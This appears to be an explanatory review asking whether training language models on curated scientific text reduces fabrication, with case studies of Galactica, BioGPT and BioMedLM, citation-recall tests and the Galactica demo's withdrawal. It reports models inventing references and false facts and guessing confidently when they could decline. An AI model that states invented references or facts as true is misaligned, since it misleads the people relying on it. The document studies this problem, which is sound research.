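# Does training on curated high-quality scientific corpora reduce fabrication?

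## What fabrication is and why cleaner training text might reduce it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities derived from an enormous body of earlier text. Its output is fluent and often correct, but sometimes it is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title and year, all of them wrong.

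Fabrication is a specific, plausible but false statement that a model produces without a source. The standard example is an invented reference. Researchers more often use the broader term hallucination, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition covers garbled summaries as well as invented references. Confabulation is the process behind fabrication, in which a model fills a gap in its knowledge with made-up detail and gives no sign of doubt.

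One proposed remedy is to train models on a curated corpus, meaning text selected by source or quality (papers, textbooks, reference works), instead of unselected web text. Whether this should work depends on why models produce false statements.

### How a model acquires its facts

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. The loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −log₂ p is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and about 6.6 bits when p = 0.01.

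This formula has no term for truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no true or false labels, and the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Training therefore adjusts the weights to make a false sentence in the corpus more likely, just as it does for a true one.

Some developers then do continued pretraining, which applies the same formula to new text, often from a single field such as medicine. Fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, usually questions paired with good answers. Post-training is any training after pretraining that shapes how the model answers. It includes fine-tuning on questions and answers, as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that would rate highly.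 How readily a model abstains, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know", depends heavily on this stage. Alansari and Luqman warn that post-training may encourage a model to give definite answers when it lacks the knowledge to do so.

The finished model can answer closed-book, from its weights alone, or with retrieval, where a search system finds relevant documents when a question is asked and adds them to the model's input. Curating the training text is most directly relevant to closed-book answers.

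### Four kinds of false output

Take a made-up protein, velasin, and four false statements that a model might produce about it.

- **Copied error.** Several health websites in the training corpus claim that velasin breaks down alcohol. It does not, and the model repeats the claim.
- **Misremembered fact.** A review article in the corpus gives the temperature at which velasin unfolds as 62 °C. The model gives 68 °C.
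- **Invented fact.** No document in the corpus names the paper that first described velasin. Asked for it, the model supplies authors, a title, a journal and a year, and there is no such paper.
- **Faulty reasoning.** The model correctly states that velasin unfolds above 62 °C and that a sample stood at 55 °C, and concludes that the protein in the sample had unfolded.

The invented paper is fabrication in the strict sense. The copied claim came from a bad source, but because the model had a source, it isn't fabrication. The wrong temperature is a borderline case because a source existed, but what the model's weights retained from it did not produce the right number, and the model gave a plausible one instead. A reader who sees only the answer usually cannot tell these cases apart.

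To sort them one has to search the training text. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of false output from 14 language models, includes such a search for some of them, and the answer varied with the task. Where models gave US senators the wrong university, the correct one was commonly present in the web corpus, which points to misremembering. Where they described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared together in any document, so there was little to copy. Software packages looked different again. Between 38% and 72% of the non-existent packages that models recommended did appear by name in web corpora. Many of those appearances were perfectly accurate in context, though, for instance as the name of a private file inside somebody's project, and a filter for false statements would have left them in. (For most of these models the corpus was a stand-in,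 because their developers have not disclosed the real one.)

A model can misremember a fact for at least two reasons. It may never have stored the fact, or it may fail to recall a fact it stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the fact. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, including reversed ones. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering directly, and still missed 11–12% when they could first write out intermediate reasoning. For these models and these facts, most errors were failures to recall what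 was already stored, which weakens the case for fixing misremembering by changing the training text.

### The case for curated text

The simplest argument is that models copy falsehoods from their training text. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that properly validated training text keeps a model from learning wrong facts and so significantly reduces hallucination. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that credits the light bulb to Thomas Edison alone because so many popular histories do. The argument is sound, but it applies only to copied errors.

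A second argument is that a model's finite number of weights can store only so much, so every advertisement and celebrity rumour it absorbs displaces something more useful. The limit on storage is well supported. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that total memorisation levelled off near the model's capacity, and that larger datasets then spread roughly the same total over more items.

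*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's recall of facts can jump abruptly as their share of the training text grows. The researchers mixed invented biographies with web text and trained small models on the mixture. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Longer training did not help much. A 70-million-weight model, with biographies at 20%, was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still memorised next to nothing. Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which training allocates the model's limited capacity to whatever lowers the average loss most. When the biographies are a small enough share of the text, using capacity for the web text always lowers the loss more.

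If that carries over to science, removing web text should reduce misremembering. However, the web text in these runs had already passed a filter for educational value. It crowded out the biographies because there was so much of it and its patterns were learnable, so text doesn't have to be false or worthless to have this effect. Limited capacity also matters most in small models. Given the storage rates that Calderon and colleagues found, capacity no longer looks like the main constraint for Wikipedia facts in the largest models, although this may well not be true of a measurement from one specialist paper.

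Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that when the training text contains more facts than a model has capacity to store, the model recalls even fewer than its capacity would allow. They propose selecting text to limit the number of facts, so that the model remembers more of what it saw. The drawback is that users may still ask about what the developer left out, and the model must then abstain or invent an answer.

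The third argument is that scientific text is checked. Referees and editors review papers, and other researchers may try to repeat the work. This checking was much of the appeal of Galactica, a model trained on 48 million scientific papers. The argument is a version of the copying argument, with the added claim that a corpus of papers contains fewer falsehoods to copy. Peer review of the papers in the corpus does nothing to stop a model from inventing papers that don't exist.

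Curated scientific text might reduce fabrication because it covers more facts, rather than because it has been checked, though supporters of curation tend to conflate the two. Alansari and Luqman list a lack of domain-specific training text among the causes of hallucination, and a scientific corpus contains many facts that a web scrape lacks, which leaves a model fewer gaps to fill. The gaps outside the corpus remain, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that rarely stated facts produce errors even when every training sentence is true. These arguments don't apply to faulty reasoning, though a corpus full of worked derivations might help with that for separate reasons.

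### Three things that "better data" can mean

The "quality" of training text can refer to three properties that can vary independently: how accurate the text is, how much it focuses on one field, and how often each fact appears in it. For example, a homeopathy forum focuses on one field but is inaccurate. A general encyclopaedia is accurate and covers many fields in little depth. A collection of biomedical abstracts is focused and mostly accurate, but many of its findings appear only once.

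How often a fact appears in training text matters even when the text's accuracy does not change. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth, using page views as a rough proxy for how common a fact is in training text. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Both groups come from the same encyclopaedia, so sloppier text is unlikely to explain the difference.

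Gu and colleagues separated the effect of frequency from that of concentration by keeping the biographies' share of the training mixture fixed while randomly removing some of them, so that each remaining biography appeared more often. The models then memorised more biographies in total, even though there were fewer to learn from.

Ordinary cleaning can push the three properties in opposite directions. Developers usually remove duplicate documents, and earlier studies summarised in *FictionalQA* (2025) found that this reduces memorisation and often improves overall performance. It may also reduce how often a model meets a given fact. The automatic filters that developers call quality filters do not necessarily measure any of the three properties. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, uses a filter designed to favour good writing over educational value, while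 other filters do the reverse. A false paragraph that is well written and instructive could pass both kinds of filter.

### Why accuracy is not the fabrication rate

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, and model B declines 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy (right ÷ questions) | 60% | 50% |
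| Wrong answers per question | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
| Wrong answers per attempt | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 17% |

A is more accurate than B but gives four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, A scores 60 − 40L and B scores 50 − 10L, so B scores higher whenever L is more than one third. B may also have learned exactly as much as A. If it had to guess on the 40 questions it declined and got a quarter of them right, it would have 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, the same as A.

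Real models behave much like this. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. Of the questions each model attempted, o4-mini got about 79% wrong and GPT-5-mini about 57%. The researchers then told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. o4-mini's results barely changed, but GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its rate of wrong answers had more than tripled with no change to its weights or training text.

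Counting errors per attempt can also mislead. One *HALoGEN* test prompts models for references that support false claims, where the proper response is to decline. Alpaca 7B, a small early model, supplied references for only 3% of the prompts, but 72% of the titles it gave did not exist. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of the prompts, and 33% of its titles did not exist. Alpaca did much worse than GPT-4 per attempt but much better per prompt, so a study that gives only one of these rates can make either model look safer, depending on which rate it reports.

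### What a fair test holds constant

To show that curated training text lowers the fabrication rate, an experimenter has to change only the text. Models pretrained from scratch should have the same architecture. In continued pretraining, both models should start from the same model, and the control should receive an equal quantity of ordinary text. The models should also be the same size, since Gu and colleagues found that the share of curated text at which a model starts to memorise it varies with model size.

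Compute should match too. A curated corpus is usually small, so training on it with equal compute means repeating it more often, which changes how often the model sees each passage as well as how accurate the text is. A careful experiment would therefore also train on a web sample of the same size, repeated as many times.

Tests of roughly this design exist for models that handle both images and text. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes one that varies only the curation and keeps architecture, training recipe and compute fixed. The curated models did better at every size tried, but the test measured capability, not fabrication. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) measures hallucination in picture captions written by a matched pair of models. The curated model's captions contained less hallucination, a net change of −0.47 on the study's measure. Shorter captions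 contributed −1.46, and a higher error rate per token added back 0.99. The curated model made fewer false statements because it wrote less, so a fair test also has to control for answer length.

The remaining factors are post-training and the freedom to abstain, which the SimpleQA figures suggest may matter more than anything else on the list. Both models should go through the same post-training and receive the same instructions about declining. Testing each model twice, once allowing it to answer "I don't know" and once requiring it to guess, would be better still. The run with required guesses shows how often each model can answer correctly, and the run that allows abstention shows what it does when it can't.

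## Galactica, a model trained on 48 million scientific papers

Galactica is a family of language models that Meta AI released in November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) present it as a possible replacement for search engines. A single model would absorb the scientific literature, then answer questions, write summaries and suggest references from memory. The five versions have between 125 million and 120 billion parameters and were trained almost entirely on scientific text.

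The team left out most of the web because models copy misinformation and training on irrelevant text wastes computing power. About half the training text of PaLM, a Google model from the same year, was social media conversations. Earlier scientific models were also trained on curated text, but with much less of it or far fewer weights.

### The corpus

Galactica's corpus held 106 billion tokens. Papers supplied 83%, computer code 7%, and reference works such as Wikipedia and open textbooks 6.5%. Databases, such as those of proteins and chemical compounds, added 2%. About 1% came from a general web scrape, which the team filtered heavily, mainly by using a handpicked list of about 200 scientific and reference sites.

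Galactica's corpus contained only the abstracts of about 40 million of its 48 million papers, so it lacked the methods, tables and reference lists of most of them. The remaining 8 million or so, in full text, supplied roughly nine tenths of the papers' tokens.

Referees had not checked all of it either. The largest single source was arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. The team dropped whole fields from the full texts it took from Semantic Scholar, a large academic search engine, "due to quality concerns", among them psychology, economics, history and philosophy. It also dropped journals whose papers averaged less than one citation. Citations measure attention, which is at best a rough guide to accuracy. The corpus was curated in that people chose its sources, but nobody measured how much of it was true.

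The models trained on 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 passes through the corpus. Their loss on held-out text kept falling for four passes, and the largest model began to overfit only at the start of the fifth. Taylor and colleagues suspect that either the quality of the text or the nature of scientific writing made so much repetition useful, but they did not test which.

Galactica handled references in an unusual way. The team replaced each citation in the corpus with the cited paper's title and first author's surname, placed between an opening and a closing marker. A user could then write a sentence, add the opening marker and let the model fill in a reference. The model generated that reference like any other text, and nothing restricted it to real titles.

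### What the model could recall

To test how much science the models had learned, the team gave them the names of 434 equations, such as Bessel's differential equation, and asked for the formulas. The team also tested them on five other sets of facts. It compared Galactica with a 2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two openly available general models, BLOOM and Meta's own OPT, each with about 175 billion weights.

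| Share correct | Galactica 120B | GPT-3 | BLOOM | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 68.2% | 49.0% | 21.4% | 8.9% |
| Products of chemical reactions | 43.1% | 35.1% | 22.4% | 12.7% |
| Mineral groups | 29.4% | 18.3% | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| Constellations of galaxy clusters | 24.2% | 20.8% | 15.0% | 21.7% |
| Properties of amino acids | 21.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% |
| Biomedical facts (BioLAMA) | 8.0% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 7.1% |

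The results on equations are the paper's best evidence for curation. If both models always offered a formula, GPT-3 got 51% of them wrong and Galactica 32%, a substantial reduction in false output. Galactica's error rate was still high after four training passes through the literature.

The advantage shrinks further down the table and disappears for the biomedical facts, even though the corpus contained 21 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the wording of the prompts was hard for every model, which is plausible because none of them reaches 10%. The biomedical facts may also appear less often in the corpus. Thousands of papers print a famous equation, while perhaps only a handful link a particular gene to a particular disease.

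On equations, Galactica's lead over GPT-3 also varied by subject. It was about 30 percentage points in physics but less than 5 in economics, one of the fields the team had excluded from the Semantic Scholar texts. There were probably few economics equations, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a scientific corpus helps because it covers more facts, not because somebody has vetted them.

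Model size affected accuracy at least as much as the training text did. Among Galactica models trained on the same corpus, the smallest got 0.5% of the equations right and the 6.7-billion-parameter model got 41.7%, which is below GPT-3's score.

### Citing from memory

Suggesting references was one of Galactica's main selling points, and the team tested it directly. The test worked as follows.

1. The researchers collected pairs of a prompt and a correct paper. One set had 644 machine-learning methods and datasets with the papers that introduced them. A second had 110 concepts from other sciences. The third had 1,869 passages from held-out papers, each cut off just before a citation.
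2. They gave the model the prompt, followed by the marker that opens a reference. For a method, the prompt was a stock sentence along the lines of "In this paper we use ResNet method".
3. The model wrote a title and a surname.
4. The researchers counted the answer as correct if it was the expected paper.

The 120-billion-parameter model gave the right paper in 51.9% of cases on the first set, 69.1% on the second and 36.6% on the third. A keyword search over the titles, abstracts and citing sentences of all the references found the right paper in 30.9%, 17.3% and 5.3% of cases. A neural search system that the team trained on 10 million examples of citations in context did worse than keyword search on the first two sets and slightly better on the third, at 8.2%.

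Taylor and colleagues took this as a sign that language models could eventually replace search for navigating the literature. But when a search system is wrong, it still returns a real paper, whereas Galactica may have made one up. The accuracy figures don't distinguish made-up papers from real but unsuitable ones.

An appendix to the paper divides wrong answers into "incorrect" and "hallucinated", though only for models with 6.7 billion weights. To choose between two ways of writing references, the team asked these models for the papers behind 1,705 machine-learning methods, then grouped the answers by how often the right paper was cited in the data. The appendix doesn't define the labels, but an incorrect answer is probably a real paper and a hallucinated one a paper that doesn't exist. The table shows most of the frequency bands for the model that wrote references as titles.

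| Citations of the right paper | Right paper | Real but wrong paper | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 31.7% | 54.5% |
| 2–4 | 30.4% | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 41.2% | 15.8% |
| 50–99 | 64.8% | 25.3% | 9.9% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 27.1% | 8.3% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.0% |

In a similar test on 4,735 datasets, the fabrication rate also fell, from 62.5% for papers with a single citation to 6.1% for those with 500 or more.

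This is a very direct measurement of fabrication, and it counts against the argument that models invent references by copying invented ones. The references in Galactica's training text came from actual papers, so apart from occasional errors it had no invented titles to copy. Galactica still invented titles in more than half of the cases where the correct paper had only one citation. The rate fell to zero for the most-cited papers. Every citation band drew on the same curated corpus, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain the drop. How often a paper appeared in the training text explains it much better.

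*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that Galactica did not fail simply because it had too little scientific training, and that more of it can make a model sound more scientific without making each statement more reliable. The figures above support a slightly different version. More text that cites a rarely cited paper would probably help the model with that paper, but it would also introduce a great many new papers with one citation each.

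The team also trained a second model of the same size using the other way of writing references, which replaces each title with an identifier made of letters and digits. For papers with one citation, this model invented references 3.5% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the model that used titles. It named the right paper only 1.8% of the time and gave the identifier of a real but wrong paper in the other 94.7% of cases, so the improvement did not come from greater knowledge. One likely explanation is that a model can assemble a believable title from common words but has much less room to improvise an arbitrary code. The change in notation cut invention about fifteenfold without any change in the quality of the papers.

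The team chose titles because they gave more correct answers, and accepted the greater risk of invented references. They suggest that this risk is worst in smaller models, but they do not report the rate of invented references for the 120-billion-weight model. Replacing invented papers with wrong ones would not clearly have been an improvement, because a reader can catch an invented paper by looking it up, while a real but irrelevant paper passes that check.

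Galactica was also biased towards frequently cited papers. To measure this, the team compared the distribution of citation counts in the corpus for the papers the model named with the distribution for the correct papers. The bias was strong in small models and shrank as the models grew, but some of it remained in the largest. Taylor and colleagues write that the model probably needs some addition before anyone uses it in production.

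Later general models also invent references and favor highly cited papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews several tests of citing from memory. In one, researchers removed the citations from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to supply them; between 64% and 68% of the suggested references existed. In a larger test, GPT-4o produced 274,000 references for 10,000 papers across many disciplines, and only 40–50% were real. About 90% of the real ones were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field.

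These percentages aren't comparable with Galactica's because the tasks differ. Invented references are also hard to count accurately. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of several models, rechecked 75 references that its automatic pipeline had classed as invented and found that 8 were real. Still, the pattern is much the same in models with very different training text, which suggests that neither web text nor scientific text causes it. Systems that search before they cite avoid much of the problem because they don't rely on memory.

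### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

Invented references show what a model does when it lacks a fact. Taylor and colleagues also tested for errors copied from training data, which one would expect a curated corpus to reduce most.

The test was *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is probable given the training text. To find questions that produce such answers, they tried out candidates on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without trying them out.

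In the original version, the model writes an answer and a person judges it. Declining to answer counts as truthful. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, which would be expected if they had learned the web's misconceptions more thoroughly. When Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better, so odd phrasing probably hadn't caused their errors.

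Galactica was tested on MC1, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a later post by the test's authors, explains that each MC1 question has one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones, and that the original scoring takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model cannot decline to answer, and random guessing would be right about one time in five.

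Galactica's largest model scored 26%, OPT 21% and BLOOM 19%. OPT and BLOOM did about as well as chance. Galactica did a little better, answering roughly 40 more of the 817 questions correctly than OPT. From these low scores, Taylor and colleagues concluded that "data alone does not cause language models to struggle at this task".

Galactica's poor score on TruthfulQA despite its curated corpus does not prove that something other than dirty data was responsible. A model can fail a multiple-choice question because it has learned the misconception, or because it has learned nothing about the subject and is guessing. One TruthfulQA question asks which relative you may not marry in California, and Galactica's corpus excluded law journals. A model that had seen neither the misconception nor the law might score near chance. The corpus also contained misconceptions, since Wikipedia and medical papers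 discuss many of them, if only to correct them.

Galactica's scores rose with model size, from 19% for the three smallest models to 24% for the 30-billion-weight model and 26% for the largest. Lin and colleagues had found that models trained largely on web text got worse as they grew. If web misconceptions caused that decline, training on a corpus with little web text should remove it, and that seems to have happened here. The comparison with OPT is loose, though, because many of the questions passed a filter based on GPT-3's mistakes and may also be unusually hard for OPT, which Meta built to resemble GPT-3. On another set of questions about misconceptions, from the BIG-bench collection of tests, Galactica led OPT by only half a percentage point (58.0% against 57.5%).

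The TruthfulQA result shows that removing most web text is not enough to make a model truthful about common misconceptions, though that text could still have been harmful. The result provides little evidence about fabrication because, as Lin and colleagues point out, their questions cover general knowledge and avoid very specific topics, while a request for a reference is highly specific.

### The demo and its withdrawal

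Meta put a public demo of Galactica online in mid-November 2022, and scientists began posting its mistakes almost at once. On 17 November Papers with Code, the Meta group behind the model, announced that it had paused the demo (quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, 2022). Researchers could still obtain the models.

Many of the complaints were about references. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because its broken and terrible* reported that the model credited real authors with papers that don't exist. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Potential for Generative AI in their Fields* (2023), an interview study, likewise describes references with plausible but invented titles, authors and journals, and sometimes a mixture of real and invented parts. The mixture makes sense because a prominent researcher's surname occurs many times in the corpus, so Galactica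 could get the name right and still invent the title.

Galactica's errors were not limited to references. When one scientist in the interview study asked it about earth science, it wrongly answered that earthquakes are the most powerful force in the solar system and that Mount Everest consists of igneous rock. A press report reposted by World Culture Pictorial describes lecture notes on bone biology that were full of errors and cited seemingly fabricated sources, as well as an answer that one plus two does not equal three.

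The same report quotes Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, calling Galactica a "random bullshit generator". He meant that the model strings words together in a way that sounds authoritative whether or not the result is true, with no motive to mislead anyone. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found much the same with his own queries. Vice quotes him as saying, "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He worried about the effects of such text entering the literature, and AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* quotes his warning of "an era of deep scientific fakes".

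According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica as a demo and a convenience for writers, comparable to a driving assistant in a car, and not a substitute for doing the science. He argued that papers written with its help would still contain new and interesting work because the researchers would supply it.

Wrong references are harder to notice than a driving assistant's errors, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. A driver can usually see when the car drifts out of its lane, but an author has to look up a suggested reference to find out that it is wrong, and the tool was meant to save that work.

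A year later, Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, gave his account, which Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Eight people had built Galactica, a tenth of the usual number for such a model at the time. They were overstretched and released a demo of a base model, meaning one with no training after pretraining, "without checks". The demo was partly meant to collect scientists' questions for later fine-tuning. Taylor complained that journalists had queried the model outside its domain, but added that the team should have known better.

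The demo shows that Galactica fabricated fluently, but not how often, because people post striking failures and rarely post correct answers. Nobody put the same questions to a web-trained model of the same size, so the demo also can't show whether training on curated papers reduced fabrication.

### An independent check

*An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (De Wynter, Wang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to such a comparison. The researchers gave nine models 75 prompts each, covering scientific papers, blog posts, general-knowledge questions, passages from famous texts and well-known opening lines. They kept the longest of five outputs for each prompt, and people then checked it against trustworthy sources.

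The 30-billion-parameter version of Galactica came last, with factual errors in 73.3% of its texts, against 46.4% across all nine models. On the prompts for scientific papers, its rate fell to 40%, but it still tied for last place with BLOOM, GPT-4 and a fine-tuned version of OPT. LLaMA, a general model from Meta, had errors in only 6.7%. When asked to continue a paper entitled "The Alaskan Malamute", Galactica gave the dog the Latin name of the Arctic fox and a weight of up to 210 kg.

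The most useful comparison is with ordinary OPT, because de Wynter and colleagues tested a version with the same number of weights as Galactica. On the scientific prompts, 6 of Galactica's 15 texts contained factual errors, compared with 4 of OPT's. The sample is too small for that difference to be meaningful, but these results show no sign that the scientific corpus helped. On the general-knowledge questions, Galactica did slightly better, getting 12 of 15 wrong while OPT got all 15 wrong.

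Galactica did better on a separate count of texts that included personal details, such as email addresses, or credited work or claims to the wrong living person. On the scientific prompts, 3 of Galactica's texts and 7 of OPT's had such problems. This count is the study's closest measure of false attribution, but the study does not report how many of the problems were invented papers. Its counts also treat a text with one error the same as a text with ten, and longer texts have more room for errors.

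### What else could explain the results

Galactica differed from the models it was compared with in its training prompts as well as its corpus. The team mixed 358 million tokens of prompts into pretraining, most of them existing test questions or chemical data rewritten as tasks with answers. These included about 181,000 training questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions on which Galactica then scored 52.9% and OPT 29.6%. The advantage was about as large on American medical licensing questions (44.4% against 22.8%), for which the prompts had included no training examples, so familiarity with one test doesn't fully explain it. But Galactica had still been trained to answer multiple-choice questions in a way that OPT had not. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of the prompts from that of the corpus.

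Galactica also had no post-training that might have taught it to decline. The citation test gave it little chance to do so anyway, because the only natural continuation after the opening marker was a reference. The results therefore show how often the model was wrong when it had to answer, but not how often it might have abstained. Known Unknowns, a small BIG-bench task, tests whether models can recognise questions that nobody can answer. The largest Galactica model scored 41.3%, below BLOOM at 50.0% and OPT at 52.2%. The task is too small to prove that training on scientific text makes a model overconfident, but the scores give no evidence that it made Galactica more cautious.

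The choice of comparison models made Galactica look better than it might have otherwise. On the equations, Galactica beat GPT-3 by 19 percentage points, but GPT-3 beat OPT by 40, even though both were trained mostly on web text. The differences between those two general models therefore mattered more than the differences between Galactica and GPT-3. The team had no equation scores for Chinchilla, a stronger general model from DeepMind with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. On 19 science and mathematics subjects from a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, Chinchilla beat Galactica in 12, although it was given five worked examples before each question and Galactica was given none. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Galactica scored 20.4%, well above PaLM's 8.8% but below the 33.6% of Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematics.

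The citation test compared Galactica only with search systems, which cannot invent a paper. It therefore could not show whether a web-trained model of the same size, given the same markers, would have invented more or fewer papers.

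## BioGPT and other small models trained only on biomedical abstracts

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022) built BioGPT, a Microsoft Research model much smaller than Galactica, by training a model with the design of GPT-2 medium from scratch on biomedical abstracts alone. OpenAI trained GPT-2 medium itself on web pages, which makes it a close counterpart to BioGPT. BioGPT has 347 million weights and GPT-2 medium has 355 million, a difference that comes only from their vocabularies.

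The corpus was 15 million PubMed records, each with a title and an abstract. Training ran for 200,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or roughly 7,000 tokens per record. Since an abstract is a few hundred tokens long, the model was probably trained on each one about twenty times. Even so, it had only about 23 weights per abstract to store the content.

Luo and colleagues also built a new vocabulary of 42,384 tokens from the abstracts. They started with short pieces of text and repeatedly merged the pair that occurred together most often, so common biomedical words tend to become single tokens.

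They then fine-tuned both models on several tasks. In relation extraction, the model reads a document and lists the relations it describes, such as which drug acts on which protein. The F1 score combines precision (the share of listed relations that are correct) with recall (the share of the document's relations that the model listed).

| Task | BioGPT | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical–disease relations (F1) | 44.98 | 37.39 |
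| Drug–target relations (F1) | 38.42 | 28.45 |
| Drug–drug interactions (F1) | 40.76 | 24.68 |
| Sorting abstracts by hallmark of cancer (F1) | 85.12 | 81.84 |

On PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about abstracts, BioGPT scored 78.2%, compared with 72.2% for the best earlier model. Luo and colleagues report no GPT-2 score for that test.

### BioMedLM

*BioMedLM* (Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues, 2024) describes a model about eight times larger, with 2.7 billion weights. Training made 8.67 passes over a corpus of 34.6 billion tokens, which includes full PubMed articles as well as abstracts. The model too has its own vocabulary, in which "thrombin" is one token, while GPT-2 splits it into "th", "rom" and "bin". In trials with much smaller models, the new vocabulary raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, from 33.05% to 34.98%.

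GPT-Neo, the general model used for comparison, is the same size as BioMedLM and has a similar design. After fine-tuning, BioMedLM beat it 50.3% to 37.7% on MedQA, 74.4% to 66.1% on PubMedQA and 95.7% to 67.1% on BioASQ, which asks yes/no questions about a supplied passage.

GPT-Neo trained on the Pile, a mixed English corpus that includes all of BioMedLM's training text, so the quality of that text doesn't explain BioMedLM's advantage. The Pile is eight times as large as BioMedLM's PubMed corpus, so with a similar amount of training GPT-Neo would have seen the PubMed articles little more than once. That advantage therefore came from repetition of the PubMed text, the absence of other text and perhaps the vocabulary.

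### Reading a supplied text and writing from memory

These scores are weak evidence about fabrication, because most of the tests included the relevant text in the prompt. PubMedQA prompts contain the abstract, and relation-extraction prompts contain the document that describes the relation. *GeneGenie*, a 2026 paper on a question-answering system for genetics, therefore classes PubMedQA as a test of reading comprehension.

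MedQA does require outside knowledge, but it offers four answers to choose from. Bolton and colleagues got their best results without having the model generate text. They ran the question through the model once with each option attached, used a small added component to turn each result into a score, and chose the option with the highest score. Because this system only selects from the listed options, it can't invent a drug, even when it picks the wrong one.

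Relation extraction comes closer to measuring fabrication, since the model has to write the relations out. On the chemical–disease task, about 51% of the relations BioGPT listed were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-2. Training on abstracts apparently helped BioGPT keep slightly closer to the source text, but the task doesn't test what it would write without a source document.

Microsoft announced on 26 January 2023 that BioGPT had shown "human parity" in analysing biomedical research to answer questions, according to Clinical Trials Arena.

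### What the models wrote unaided

Luo and colleagues tested free writing by giving BioGPT and GPT-2 the name of a drug or drug target and letting each model continue. They judged whether the output was meaningful and fluent, but did not score whether it was true. They print results for seven names, and BioGPT was broadly right about the four more familiar ones. For example, it correctly described xylazine as a veterinary sedative, while GPT-2 called it an ingredient of "bath salts". The results for the other three are given below.

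| Name | GPT-2's continuation | BioGPT's continuation | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricitabine | One of three drugs in a depression trial | An approved drug for leukaemia and related disorders | An experimental HIV drug |
| CP-673451 | The numbers up to 50 | An inhibitor of two enzymes involved in inflammation | An inhibitor of receptors for a growth factor, PDGF |
| BIIB-021 | A file name and a reference about the war on terror | A blocker of a bradykinin receptor, for inflammation | An inhibitor of the protein Hsp90, studied in cancer |

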